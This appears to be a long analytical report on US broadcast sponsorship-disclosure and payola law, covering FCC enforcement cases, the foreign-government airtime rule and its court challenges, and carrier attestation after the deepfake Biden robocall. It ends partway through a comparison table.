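A video news release is a ready-made news story that a company or agency gives to stations for free. It may include an actor playing a reporter and a script for the presenter to read. Broadcasters and the FCC disagree about when stations must name the supplier, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Broadcast and Cable Television* (2013). The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed both sides.

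If the subject is political or controversial, a station that airs a free film must announce who supplied it, even if the station received nothing else. For commercial subjects, the FCC has acted against stations whose footage focused on a brand more than the story reasonably required. It proposed a $4,000 fine for one such case at KMSP-TV in Minnesota in 2011. Some broadcasters see these films as press releases, which need no announcement, and point out that nobody pays them to use the material. Others have stopped using the films. The FCC asked for comments on the question in 2005 but had not acted on them by January 2013.

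Product placement raises a similar difficulty. Under the FCC's guidance, a carmaker can lend a car to a detective show for a chase without any announcement. If a character also praises the car's speed, the broadcaster must name the sponsor, but can do so in the closing credits. Said's *Embedded Advertising and the Venture Consumer* (2010) describes an episode of the NBC series *Chuck* in which a character savours a Subway sandwich and murmurs the chain's slogan. NBC disclosed the deal, but Said argues that few viewers notice such credits. The rule does not cover films shown in cinemas or most cable programming.

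Sometimes the broadcaster does not know about the deal either. Ruben Studdard, who won *American Idol* in 2003, reportedly took at least $10,000 from a clothing company to wear its jerseys on the show. He kept this from the producers, who had banned such deals. The law requires both the payer and the person paid to tell the station, but they have the most reason to keep quiet.

The FCC's 1963 guidance, which remained largely unchanged when the GAO reported, also said that a station receiving "expensive kinescope prints" on controversial issues should find out who was paying for them, because someone must be. Kinescopes were films shot from a television screen, like those of the Kohler hearings. The GAO observed that digital video had made such material much cheaper to produce and distribute. Generative AI further weakens the inference that a sponsor must be paying.

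### How often the FCC acted

The FCC does not routinely monitor broadcasts for missing announcements. It relies mostly on complaints, but outsiders rarely know about a hidden payment, as with the newspaper rule.

According to the GAO, the FCC opened 369 sponsorship cases from 2000 through 2011, just over 1% of all the cases that the responsible division opened. It sent 242 letters of inquiry and took enforcement action in 22 cases, or about two a year. The cases that ended in a proposed fine or a settlement took between 10 months and just over five years. When the FCC sent a letter but took no action, the median case took 38 months to close, and the agency generally did not tell the station that the case was closed. Stations were therefore often unsure whether what they had done was legal. In 2011 the FCC set a goal of resolving 90% of sponsorship cases within 15 months, but dropped it the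 following year.

Enforcement could take a lot of publicity. The FCC opened three cases after more than 18,000 complaints about a syndicated host who had discussed the federal No Child Left Behind education programme without disclosing that the discussion was sponsored. It proposed fines of over $70,000 in total for two station owners and warned the company that produced the programmes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Fines for Political Sponsorship ID* (2007). The stations had not made the programmes, but they were at fault for not asking whether anyone had paid the host.

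Penalties later grew, though not always for the worst deception. In 2011 a New Hampshire radio station ran ads for a hydroelectric project that shared its name with the company paying for them. The ads named the project but did not include the words "paid for" or "sponsored by". In 2016 the station's owner, Cumulus Media, agreed to pay $540,000, a record for a single station, according to TVNewsCheck's *$500K Political Ad Fine Cause For Concern*. Listeners could probably have guessed who was behind those ads. The FCC took no action over the NextGen ads, even though viewers were less likely to guess that Steyer was behind them.

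The Cumulus penalty did not prevent further lapses, either. RadioInsight reported that the FCC found seven Cumulus stations had apparently omitted proper announcements 26 times in 2017 and 2018. The company had promised to report violations within 15 days, but it took nearly eight months to report some of these.

### Sinclair and the paid news stories

The largest case concerned Sinclair Broadcast Group, a major owner of local television stations. In April 2016 the FCC received an anonymous complaint that the Huntsman Cancer Foundation was paying for stories about the Huntsman Cancer Institute. Sinclair had broadcast the material more than 1,700 times, according to TV Technology's *FCC Slaps Sinclair With $13M Fine for Sponsorship ID Violation*. Some of it ran during local news and looked like the stations' own reporting.

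Sinclair also aired longer programmes about the institute. Sinclair argued that these programmes showed the institute's logo and welcomed viewers "from the Huntsman Cancer Institute". According to Broadcast Law Blog's *Proposed $13,376,200 Fine Illustrates FCC Concern over Sponsorship Identification Issues*, the FCC replied that the announcements said the programmes were sponsored but not by whom. The fine the FCC proposed in December 2017 came to less than $8,000 per broadcast.

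In May 2020 Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million to settle this and two other investigations, one of which concerned its failed attempt to buy Tribune Media. The total is therefore a poor measure of what the missing announcements cost the company.

Outsiders also uncovered a later political case. For a year and a half from late 2021, two Idaho radio stations owned by Townsquare Media ran a weekly show, eventually called *Keep Idaho Red*, that sounded like their own public-affairs programming. The state Republican Party, and later a local party official who co-hosted it, paid for the airtime, Radio World reported. The news site BoiseDev found that the show lacked the required announcements and was missing from the stations' political files, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Why two Idaho radio stations are receiving a $500,000 fine* (2024). The record-keeping duty helped here because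 a reporter could check the files.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the FCC warned radio stations against secretly giving musicians more airplay in return for free performances at station events. It then investigated iHeartMedia, a large radio company, for 14 months. iHeart denied any such trade and said artists performed for the publicity.

The settlement, the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026), requires the company to appoint a compliance officer and report to its board every year. It also imposes new disclosure requirements, but it includes no fine or admission of guilt (Coats, 2026, *iHeartMedia Settles FCC Payola Probe Over Free Artist Sets*). The FCC did not identify any specific conduct that broke a rule, according to the broadcast lawyer David Oxenford (2026, *FCC Consent Decree With iHeart Discusses how Exchanging Airplay for Discounts*). The settlement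 may therefore change how iHeart books its festivals, but it does not show how common the practice was.

The Supreme Court also limited the FCC's power to fine in June 2026, when it ruled 8–1 that a company that refuses to pay is entitled to a jury trial before the government can collect (Coats 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*). Stations still have reasons to settle, since they depend on the FCC for their licences. But a small fine is now a weaker threat, because a trial could cost the government more than it would recover.

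The same month, a rule took effect that requires stations to disclose on air when they know a foreign government supplied an ad or a paid public-service announcement, although the FCC (2026) waived the rule's technical requirements.

### A cheap rule with weak spots

Said calls sponsorship disclosure law "largely ineffective" but opposes expanding it. On this view, many viewers already know that companies pay for placements, and they may prefer cheap, uninterrupted entertainment to more notices. That argument is reasonable for a product placed in a comedy but much less persuasive for a news report or a political ad, where the audience's trust depends on who is speaking.

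The argument for the rule is that it places little burden on broadcasters. Ordinary commercials need no separate announcement when the sponsor is obvious, and most broadcasters told the GAO that compliance was manageable. Staff already review programmes before they air, and they ask the producer for an announcement if a programme seems to focus too much on a product. Some stations refuse to use video news releases, which suggests that the rule also has a deterrent effect.

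Advertisers who want to be named would name themselves without the rule, so their good compliance is weak evidence that it works. Nobody has measured how many hidden payments there were before and after a change in the rule or its enforcement. The number of cases is not a substitute for that measurement, because it depends on who complains.

The FCC could act against Sinclair and Townsquare because a station that sells airtime or news coverage directly to the sponsor knows who is paying, and its contracts can prove it. When the sponsor works through a committee, the station can usually accept the committee's word, and the true payer stays hidden even if everyone follows the procedure.

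Moran proposes extending the station's duty to cover the people who fund a sponsoring group, as well as those who sit on its board. For some groups this would be easy. When KGW, an Oregon station, ran ads by the American Principles Fund in 2014, a clerk could have found in a few minutes of searching federal election records that one man, Sean Fieler, had provided 98.6% of the group's money. The same search would not identify the donors of a group that keeps them secret, so a station would also need the power, or the obligation, to turn such a group away.

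## Why did payola survive the laws against it?

Payola is an undisclosed payment to a station or its staff for playing or promoting something, usually a record. In the United States, a record company may pay a station to play a song if the station announces the payment on the air, according to FCC guidance. But the company gains more if listeners think the station chose the song because it was good, so it has a reason to hide the payment.

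Payola is older than radio. Music publishers were already paying performers to sing their songs when their main product was sheet music. Around the time of the First World War, all the large American publishers formed an association to stop the payments, but the payments continued. Each publisher wanted its rivals to stop but did better itself by paying.

### What the hearings found

In the 1950s radio lost ground to television, and stations turned to recorded music introduced by disc jockeys. Rock 'n' roll and many new independent labels increased the competition for airtime. Promoters paid whoever picked the records, usually the disc jockey but sometimes the record librarian or programme manager, according to Kielbowicz and Lawson. They paid from a few dollars to several hundred dollars a song, mostly in cash, and some disc jockeys more than doubled their salaries.

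Congress took up payola while investigating rigged television quiz shows. In October 1959 Burton Lane, president of a songwriters' guild, wrote to the House subcommittee running the investigation that bribery had become "a prime factor" in deciding which records stations played. The subcommittee widened its inquiry, and disc jockeys and station managers testified about the payments. The FCC asked every station for details and learned that almost all radio stations accepted free records. Many received several copies of the same record, and free records often ended up as door prizes at dances the stations promoted on the air. The FTC filed complaints against at least 103 record companies.

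The best-known witness was Dick Clark, the host of *American Bandstand* on ABC television. He reportedly had connections with 19 music businesses, including six publishing houses, seven record companies and a talent agency. Committee staff concluded that he had pushed songs in which he had an interest, though statisticians for Clark and for the government disagreed over whether the playlists showed this. Clark profited because his own investments rose in value when his show made a song popular. He had not taken money from outside firms to promote their records, so a rule about payments did not apply to him. ABC made him sell his music holdings, although all three big networks had affiliated record labels.

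### Why the FCC had not acted

The music trade knew about payola, and magazines had written about it in the mid-1950s. In December 1959 the US Attorney General reported that the FCC's existing rules covered the worst cases. The FCC had not acted on them, partly because most of its commissioners believed it should interfere as little as possible with programmes.

The commissioners were also close to the companies they regulated and routinely accepted their gifts, from Thanksgiving turkeys to colour television sets. In 1958 the House subcommittee reprimanded the chairman, John Doerfer, for taking favours from Storer Broadcasting while it had business before the FCC. The FCC renewed Storer's licences after the Kohler films with only a note in the file. Doerfer resigned in March 1960, after Congress learned that he had lied about his contacts with Storer.

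Even a more willing regulator would have had trouble finding the payments. By the mid-1950s, film studios, independent producers and syndicators were making many of the programmes that advertisers had once controlled. Someone could add a paid mention to a show at any stage, and the station that broadcast it might not know.

### The 1960 amendments

About two weeks after Doerfer's contacts with Storer came to light, the FCC overcorrected. In a notice of 16 March 1960, it told stations that they might have to make a sponsor announcement for free records and props. Broadcasters complained that they would have to interrupt their music to say who had supplied each disc. The FCC received about 500 official comments, and at the industry's convention in April the five commissioners gave four different interpretations of the notice.

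The broadcasters took their complaint to Congress, which was already rewriting the statute. Lawyers for the networks and the industry's trade association helped a House committee draft an exemption. Under it, a station need not announce anything it gets free or for a nominal charge, unless the supplier gets a mention beyond what the item's use on the programme reasonably requires. Industry representatives also helped write the 27 examples that explained the exemption. A station need not announce one free copy of a record, but it must make an announcement if it gets more copies than it needs for broadcasting. If a perfume maker gives a game show five dozen bottles and the producer keeps the ones that contestants don't win, the station must tell the audience.

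Broadcasters plainly wrote much of this for their own convenience, but the exemption is sensible. Stations got almost every record free, so a notice on each one would not have helped listeners tell which songs a label had paid extra to promote.

Congress also extended the duty to disclose beyond the station. Anyone who pays to put material into a programme, or accepts such a payment, must tell the next party in the chain of production, and each party must pass the information on until it reaches the broadcaster. Employees must tell their employers. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The rule benefited station owners, since disc jockeys' private deals earned the station nothing and competed with its own advertising. But a disc jockey who reported a bribe would probably have lost either the money or the job.

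The statute still did not cover ownership interests like Clark's, but Congress left the FCC free to write its own rule on them. In May 1961 the FCC proposed that stations announce when they, their staff or anyone who owned at least 10% of them had a financial interest in something a programme promoted. One law firm asked whether a comedian's telephone routine would require an announcement if the station's janitor owned 50 shares in AT&T. The broadcasters suggested limiting the rule to substantial interests, or to employees who had influenced the programme. Either limit would have exempted the janitor and still covered Clark, but the FCC adopted neither. The FCC had angered Congress by trying to cap the amount of advertising, and the proposal lapsed.

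The scandal also led many station managers to take the choice of music away from disc jockeys and impose central playlists, which some observers credit with the rise of Top 40 radio. Promoters then had fewer people to persuade, and each of those people controlled more airtime.

### The middlemen

Record labels increasingly paid independent promoters, outside contractors who pressed stations to play particular songs. This put another firm between the label and the station, and the label could describe the money as a promotion fee. Hidden payments made this way were still illegal, because the statute covers indirect payments too. According to Macmillan's *Manipulating Playlists with Payola*, prominent labels were paying these promoters up to $80 million a year before an investigation led the labels to cut most of these ties.

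Independent promoters were still around in 2005, when the New York attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, announced a settlement with Sony BMG. Hits Daily Double's *Sony BMG Admits Wrongdoing, Agrees to Pay $10 Million Fine* lists five methods that Spitzer's office found, including the use of independent promoters as conduits for payments. Labels also paid stations and their staff in kind. Spin described a deal with the label Epic that tied the cost of four trips to Miami, with a hotel, to airplay on the station WKSE. The station allegedly played two other Epic artists as part of the deal. Other labels' gifts included laptops and baseball tickets.

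Warner Music settled for $5 million and Universal for $12 million. Inside Music Media's *The Hypocrisy of the Payola Settlement* put the total from the four major labels at about $30 million, with another $6.25 million from the station owners CBS Radio and Entercom. Some of the money went to music education in New York State.

In *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein* (2007), Adelstein conceded that the FCC had never investigated the many allegations of payola, and had received no credible evidence until Spitzer's inquiry implicated hundreds of stations. Unlike a listener, an investigator can read a label's internal records and find the deal without anyone confessing to it.

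In April 2007 the FCC settled with four of the largest station owners for $12.5 million. Entercom paid $4 million, Clear Channel $3.5 million, CBS Radio $3 million and Citadel $2 million, according to Next TV's *FCC Releases Payola Consent Decree*. Radio World reported that the companies admitted no guilt and that the payments were formally a "voluntary contribution" to the US Treasury. The decrees covered 1,653 stations (Dunbar, 2007, *4 radio broadcast firms fined $12.5 Million*), so the companies paid about $7,600 a station. *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement* (Reidel, 2010) suggested that such settlements might be a bargain for broadcasters, since they could have lost their licences over the dropped charges.

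The other terms were more demanding. Each company had to log every item worth more than $25 that it received from a record label, limit the gifts and travel its staff could accept, train its programming staff every year and appoint compliance officers. The FCC could inspect the logs on request. An owner that kept honest logs could detect an employee's deal on its own, whereas the 1960 law had relied on the employee to report it.

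The four groups also agreed to set aside 8,400 half-hour blocks for independent music, in what Adweek's *Broadcasters in Payola Deal* called a voluntary side deal. Spread evenly over 1,653 stations, that is about two and a half hours per station, or 0.03% of a year's broadcasting.

### Did playlists change?

In *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, Copps proposed judging the 2007 agreements by whether listeners would hear more independent and local musicians on the radio a year later. Paul Porter of the watchdog group Industry Ears predicted in Pollstar that playlists would remain virtually unchanged.

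*Same Old Song* (2009), by the musicians' advocacy group Future of Music Coalition, checked this with playlist data for each year from 2005 to 2008 from Mediaguide, a company that tracks radio airplay. It sorted record labels into five categories and calculated each one's share of airplay nationally and in seven formats, including country, active rock and pop. The major labels' share stayed between 78% and 82% throughout, according to Benton's *Radio Stations Playing Same Old Songs*. Independent labels, which had about 30% of the US music market, gained a little in country and on non-commercial stations that play adult album alternative, a mix of rock, folk and similar music.

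The agreements had failed Copps's test. But the playlists cannot show whether payola had stopped, and the coalition itself cautioned against reading them that way. Major labels could dominate airplay without bribery because they have bigger budgets, better-known artists and long relationships with stations. Programmers avoid risk by playing proven hits, which leaves few places for new songs from any label.

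Payola could also end without changing the major labels' share. If Sony BMG had been paying a station to play its song in place of a Warner song, ending the payments would change which song listeners heard but not the major labels' combined share. And a stable share doesn't prove that payola continued at the same level, since the advantage from past payments can outlast them.

The study's dates are also a problem. It had no data from before the investigations, and Sony BMG settled in July 2005, so some labels were already changing their behaviour in the first year covered. The last year ended only 20 months after the FCC's decrees. Data on individual songs would have been more informative, especially if researchers could match a sudden jump in airplay to a label's payment records.

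### The case for letting labels pay

Some economists think the laws failed because they tried to suppress a normal price. Coase (1979), in *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting*, argued that people who sell records naturally pay for airtime because it is scarce and valuable to them. On this view, payment directs airtime to whoever values it most, and a ban protects established companies because a newcomer with a promising record and no reputation can no longer buy airtime. Burton Lane's letter fits the theory, since established songwriters had reason to dislike competition from rock 'n' roll.

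Copps argued the opposite, that only artists backed by big labels could afford payola, so independents lost out. Each account may be right for its own period. A small label in the 1950s could pay a disc jockey $50, but it could not have matched the sums that major labels later paid promoters.

Rennhoff (2009), in *The Competitive Effects of "Consideration Payments"*, used Billboard's charts to test the effect of the 1960 law, measuring musical variety by the styles of the charting artists. Variety and total record sales fell after the law, which supports Coase, but smaller labels may have gained better access to the charts, which does not. Rennhoff concluded that the payments had reduced stations' risk in playing a record. The main difficulty is that many stations moved to central playlists at about the same time, which could have reduced variety even if the payments had continued.

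Reidel extended Coase's argument by adding advertisers. Radio stations get most songs through blanket licences, which charge one fee for a whole catalogue, so a songwriter who would gain a lot from airplay can't offer a song for less. Payola works as a discount on that fee. Without it, stations choose the songs that attract the customers their advertisers want, which may not be the ones listeners enjoy most.

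Reidel's example has two listeners and one station, which plays one song and one ad. The only advertiser, McDonald's, will pay $10 if the station plays Taylor Swift's "Fearless", because Swift's fans eat more burgers, and nothing if it plays Barbra Streisand's "Evergreen". The station pays the singer $5 whichever song it plays. Airplay would bring Streisand $20 in extra downloads and Swift $1. Each singer has already spent a few dollars making her song, which explains the singers' losses.

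| Gain or loss | If "Fearless" plays | If "Evergreen" plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Station | $5 | −$5 |
| Swift | $2 | −$4 |
| Streisand | −$3 | $22 |
| Two listeners' enjoyment | $15 | $16 |
| Total | $19 | $29 |

The station plays "Fearless", although "Evergreen" would be better overall and slightly better for the listeners. If singers could pay for airplay, the station would choose "Evergreen", because Streisand would offer up to $25, while Swift and McDonald's together would offer at most $16.

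The example shows that payola can help listeners, but not that it usually will. Suppose one listener values "Evergreen" at $7 rather than $10, so that the listeners together prefer "Fearless" by $15 to $13. If Streisand's download sales are the same, she still makes the highest offer, and payola gives the listeners the song they like less. Reidel would reply, fairly, that people buy the music they enjoy, so a label's willingness to pay is evidence of what its audience likes. But that willingness depends on how much buyers spend, and most listeners never buy the record.

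### Is hidden payment worse than open payment?

A larger objection is that Streisand's payment does not need to be secret. The law already lets her buy the airtime if the station discloses the payment. Coase's argument is therefore a good defence of paid airplay but a weaker defence of payola.

Reidel argued that the law makes it more expensive to advertise a song than a burger, because the required announcements take up airtime and carry a stigma, and ordinary commercials don't need them. Reidel also doubted that payola deceives anyone in a way that matters. The economists Marie Connolly and Alan Krueger had compared it to a professor bribing the editor of a journal whose readers expect the best articles. Reidel replied that radio stations do not choose songs on merit, because they are trying to deliver profitable customers to advertisers.

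A station that chooses songs to attract burger buyers must still play what they like, or they will switch it off, though listeners may think too highly of how stations pick their music. A station paid by a label can play songs they like less. Announcing the payment also takes little airtime, perhaps a few seconds a song. If a label will pay a great deal for secret airplay and much less once the station has to announce it, most of the difference is probably what the label would pay for listeners to believe, wrongly, that nobody paid for the song to be played.

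Payola also misleads people who never hear the broadcast. Some stations report their playlists to the companies that compile music charts, so a paid song can look popular to other stations and to shops. The FCC therefore expects more diligence from these stations.

### Free concerts and streaming

In January 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn told the FCC that stations were offering artists more airplay in return for free concerts, a trade sometimes called "showola". American Songwriter reported that the stations profited from tickets and sponsorship while artists and labels paid the costs, and that new artists tended to play the most free shows. A free performance is something of value even though no cash changes hands, so the disclosure rules apply if the station gives airplay in exchange.

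It is hard to prove that a station traded airplay for a free performance. The FCC allows artists to perform free if nobody trades airplay for it, and a station has good reasons to play the music of an artist it has booked. Artists on tour also often have a new record out.

The settlement that ended the FCC's investigation of iHeart in July 2026 resembles the one the company signed in 2007 under its old name, Clear Channel. Both required annual training and an employee hotline. More usefully, the 2026 agreement also requires iHeart to report which artists it invited to its main events, whether they agreed, what it paid them, and how much airplay they received in the three months before and after the performance. If the reports include the airplay of artists who declined, the FCC can check whether those who accepted gained more. Artists with new records may be more likely both to accept and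 to gain airplay anyway, so a gap would justify an investigation but would not prove that iHeart traded airplay for performances. The first reports are due in mid-2027, and the reporting ends after three years.

iHeart must also tell invited artists that performing will not affect their airplay, and must list the performers on a website with a note that their airplay may naturally rise. The warning to artists is probably more valuable than the website, which few listeners will visit. The FCC (2026) presented the agreement mainly as a way to treat artists fairly. That gives someone other than the listener a reason to report a deal, since an artist who feels pressured knows about it first-hand, although a new artist may be afraid to complain about the country's largest owner of radio stations.

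Streaming services have no such duty, because the sponsorship statute applies to broadcasters. In 2020 Spotify introduced Discovery Mode, which lets artists and labels accept a lower royalty on chosen songs in return for a better chance that its software will recommend them. This is much like the discount that Reidel said radio's blanket licences prevent. A radio station that made the same bargain would have to announce the deal when it played the song. The FTC could still act against a service whose hidden promotion deceived its users, as it acted against record companies in 1959, but it would have to show the deception, and a missing announcement would not be enough.

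## Can a carrier be made to verify what its customers say?

The sponsorship and payola laws depend on what people choose to tell a station. US regulators have since tried twice to make carriers rely on more than their customers' word. In 2021 the FCC ordered broadcasters to search government records before leasing airtime, but a court ruling left them only having to ask the customer. A 2019 law sets a stricter duty for phone carriers, which must vouch for the numbers their callers display. That duty was already in force when voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI-cloned voice of President Biden in January 2024.

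### The rule on foreign governments

A foreign government cannot hold a US broadcast licence, but it can rent time on a licensed station, even its whole schedule. In the late 2010s, reports emerged that China and Russia were doing this. An arm of the Chinese government had used a subsidiary to lease nearly all the airtime of a station near Washington. Stations had to name whoever paid them, but did not have to say that the payer was working for a foreign state.

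The FCC's 2021 rule required them to announce both the foreign entity behind a leased programme and its country. It covered governments, political parties, US-based foreign media outlets and agents under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). That law requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department. Each time a station signed or renewed a lease, it had to:

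1. tell the lessee about the disclosure rule;
2. ask whether the lessee was a foreign governmental entity;
3. ask whether the lessee knew of any such entity further back in the production or distribution chain that had offered an inducement to air the programme;
4. search for the lessee's name on the Justice Department's FARA website and in the FCC's reports on foreign media outlets;
5. keep a record of all this.

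The database search was the only step that did not rely on the lessee's own account. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's lobbying group, went to court to remove the search requirement.

### Why the database search fell

In *National Association of Broadcasters v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, based its decision on the wording of section 317's reasonable-diligence clause. The clause requires a station to use diligence "to obtain" information "from its employees, and from other persons with whom it deals directly". The court read those words as limits. A station must try to get information from its staff and sponsors, but the clause does not require it to search government websites.

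The FCC argued that diligence in obtaining an answer includes checking it. The court held that the clause creates "a duty of inquiry, not a duty of investigation", citing its own 1983 decision in Loveday, the case about the tobacco companies' front group. The FCC also relied on its general power to write rules that carry out section 317, but the court ruled that a power to fill gaps does not let an agency change a choice Congress has made. The court left the other four steps in place.

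A critic writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation accused the judges of "an inflexible adherence to statutory text" and of not knowing the history behind it. The complaint has some force, because a sponsor with something to hide is unlikely to answer a station truthfully. But Congress specified whom a station must ask, and it could have required stations to check public records too.

Searching the FARA database would probably have caught few secret agents anyway, because it lists only people who have registered. It could expose only a lessee that had registered with the Justice Department but failed to tell the radio station. The sponsor of Russia's Radio Sputnik did not have to register until the department won a court order in 2019, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' *Reply Brief of Petitioner* (2025). A station searching for its name before then would have found nothing.

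### Certificates and screenshots

The FCC's replacement, published in the Federal Register (2024), makes the lessee supply the evidence. A station can choose between two methods. Under the certification option, the station and the lessee each complete a one-page tick-box form or use their own wording. The station confirms that it explained the rule and asked the required questions, and the lessee states whether it is a foreign governmental entity. Under the screenshot option, the lessee searches for its own name on the two government sites and sends the station screenshots of the results. The court had struck out almost the same search when stations had to do it. The screenshot option came from a hypothetical raised at oral argument in that case.

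Under both options, a station complies by asking the lessee. If the lessee never replies, the station can still air the programme and does not have to tell the FCC, which dropped a proposal to require such reports. If the lessee lies, the station is not responsible for the lie. But if a foreign government later proves to be behind the programme, the FCC can still examine whether the station should have asked again. The station must keep its paperwork for at least a year, but can keep it in private files. Reporters can still read the leases, which stations have to post online.

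Written questions have some value because they alert a lessee who did not know about the rule, and a signed false answer is useful evidence that a later concealment was deliberate.

### The 2025 decision

The FCC also extended the rule to paid public-service announcements and issue ads, which it defines as paid messages on politics or controversial public questions that do not come from a candidate. Candidates' own ads and ordinary commercials stayed exempt. Brendan Carr, in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting in Part*, considered the new checks lawful but objected that the FCC had given no fair notice of the extension. The broadcasters sued again, and on 1 August 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled against them on every point in *National Association of Broadcasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025).

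The court saw no conflict with its 2022 ruling. A station deals directly with its lessee, so the FCC can specify how the station must question the lessee and what documents it must request. Stations must "ask the right questions, not require the right answers". The broadcasters also challenged the question about the production chain, but the FCC had adopted it in 2021 and the 60-day deadline for a challenge had passed.

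In considering their complaint about notice, the judges found that the association had known the contents of unpublished drafts and had lobbied to change them. They inferred that at least one commissioner had leaked the details, and wrote that this took "industry capture" to a new low.

The First Amendment argument matters more for other gatekeeper duties. The court agreed with the broadcasters that the rule depends on the content of speech, because an ad supporting a candidate is exempt if the candidate buys it but not if an outside group does. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such distinctions, and few laws survive it, but the judges declined to apply it here. They reasoned that broadcasters hold licences to use scarce public frequencies and have always accepted conditions in return. The rule also requires disclosure but stops no one from speaking, and the judges saw no danger that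 it would drive a viewpoint off the air.

The court assumed instead that "exacting scrutiny" applied, which requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. The FCC had good evidence of undisclosed foreign programming on leased time, but none of a foreign government secretly buying an issue ad or a public-service announcement. The court answered that a rule need not be necessary in every case it covers, and that the lack of evidence might only mean such sponsors are hard to find. That reasoning could support almost any disclosure rule, so the decision depends heavily on the burden being small. A station fills in one page or asks for a screenshot, and is not liable if the lessee fails to cooperate.

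The rule therefore survived partly because it was weak. The judges did not decide whether it unlawfully compels stations to speak, because the broadcasters had not argued that it did. The decision gives little support to a duty that would force stations to turn away lessees who could not prove who they were, or to duties on websites or AI companies, which hold no broadcast licence. The Supreme Court's 1913 ruling on newspapers is similarly limited, because it depended on their access to cheap postage.

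### What asking costs

Estimates of how many leases the rule covers differed by a factor of more than 30. The FCC counted 5,524 time-brokerage agreements in stations' public files. The National Association of Broadcasters (2025) estimated nearly 200,000 leases by applying six owners' average of 15.7 per station to the whole industry. The FCC replied that the six were unlikely to be typical. They had supplied their figures to support a request to suspend the 2021 rule, so their stations may well lease more time than most. But the FCC's count was surely too low, because the rule also covers informal leases, whatever they are called.

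Broadcasters also expected a lot of repeated work. A station has to question a lessee only once a year if the programme stays the same. If a church uses its usual slot for a panel discussion instead of a service, the station must question it again, so someone has to check the file each time to see whether the programme has changed. Cox Media Group told the FCC that the cost of a second round of checks would be "far from 'minimal'". Several broadcasters had found no foreign-government programmes in the first round, according to Communications Daily (2023). The FCC assumed that one broadcaster in ten would need a few hours of outside legal advice at $300 an hour, but the association pointed to a government fee table that starts at $500 for a lawyer with one year's experience.

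The FCC had already cut the forms from two and a half pages to one, let stations keep their existing wording and exempted current leases until renewal. The FCC's *Information Collection Being Submitted for Review and Approval* (2025) estimates that all sponsorship paperwork, domestic and foreign, takes 347,851 hours and costs about $2 million a year. That averages less than seven hours for each of the 52,760 respondents.

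The broadcasters' better objection was that the checks would not work, because an unregistered agent could truthfully send a screenshot showing that it was not in the FARA database. They added that the known cases involved fewer than 0.1% of more than 12,000 commercial stations. The FCC replied that nobody can count sponsors who stay hidden. That fairly answers the statistic but not the point about screenshots, because hidden agents could pass the check however many there were.

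After several delays, the certificate or screenshot has been required for new and renewed leases since 7 June 2026. For issue ads and paid public-service announcements, the FCC (2026) suspended the diligence steps for up to two years while it weighs their costs against their benefits. During the suspension, a station must announce a foreign government's role in such an ad only if it actually knows of it. The ordinary duty to identify sponsors still applies, as the law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Further Delays* (2026). But the station has little reason to also ask whether a foreign government is involved, because a yes would oblige it to make the announcement.

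### How a phone carrier vouches for a number

A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which is known as spoofing. To make this harder, Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019. Under that law and the FCC's rules, phone carriers must authenticate calls with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature with one of three grades:

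- **A:** the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number.
- **B:** the carrier knows the customer but not whether the customer has the right to use the number.
- **C:** the carrier knows only where the call entered its network.

The receiving carrier checks the signature and can then use the grade, along with other signs of fraud, to decide whether to connect the call, mark it as suspicious or block it. A valid signature proves which carrier signed the call and that nobody altered the number on the way, but not that the carrier had good grounds for the grade.

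### The Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a voice like Biden's urged them to stay at home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had made the recording with an acquaintance, using publicly available software and $150, according to a commissioner's statement published by the FCC. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official who was running a write-in campaign for Biden, CyberScoop reported.

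Kramer sent the calls through a company called Life Corporation, which used the carrier Lingo Telecom to put them on the public network. According to the FCC's notice against Lingo, the carrier gave 2,000 of the calls an A grade, vouching that the caller had the right to use Sullivan's number. In Compliance Magazine later put the number of messages at nearly 4,000. The false grade made other carriers less likely to block the calls or warn the people receiving them.

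In May 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo, its first action of this kind, and Lingo settled in August for $1 million. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024) reports that under the settlement Lingo can give an A only when Lingo itself assigned the caller's number. It must also use independent records to verify the identity and line of business of each customer and of each company that passes calls to it. These terms suggest that Lingo had been relying too much on what its customers told it. Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* adds that Lingo can accept calls only from companies that respond when investigators try to trace a call to its source.

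The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). Although he had not physically placed the calls, the FCC treated him as the person who initiated them because he had written the script, commissioned the voice, picked Sullivan's number and arranged the transmission, the law firm Perkins Coie explained. He admitted his role to NBC News and claimed he had wanted to prompt stricter regulation, according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC settles with voice provider over political deepfake robocalls*. His fine was based on the law against deceptive caller ID and Lingo's penalty on the rules for signing calls, so neither case depended on proving that it is illegal to clone a president's voice.

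New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary amounted to a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts, even though he had confessed to making the calls. The criminal case took 17 months, whereas the carrier had accepted a penalty within about seven months of the calls.

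### Asking, attesting and verifying

In both episodes, a carrier passed on a false or missing account of who was speaking, but the law required different things of each carrier. A station with a foreign lessee has to ask the lessee who is speaking. Lingo had to attest, meaning it vouched for a fact in its own name, and its settlement now requires it to verify.

| Duty | What the carrier does | When the carrier is at fault | How a liar gets through |
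| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | Puts a question to the customer and files any reply | It did not ask | Gives a false answer, or none |
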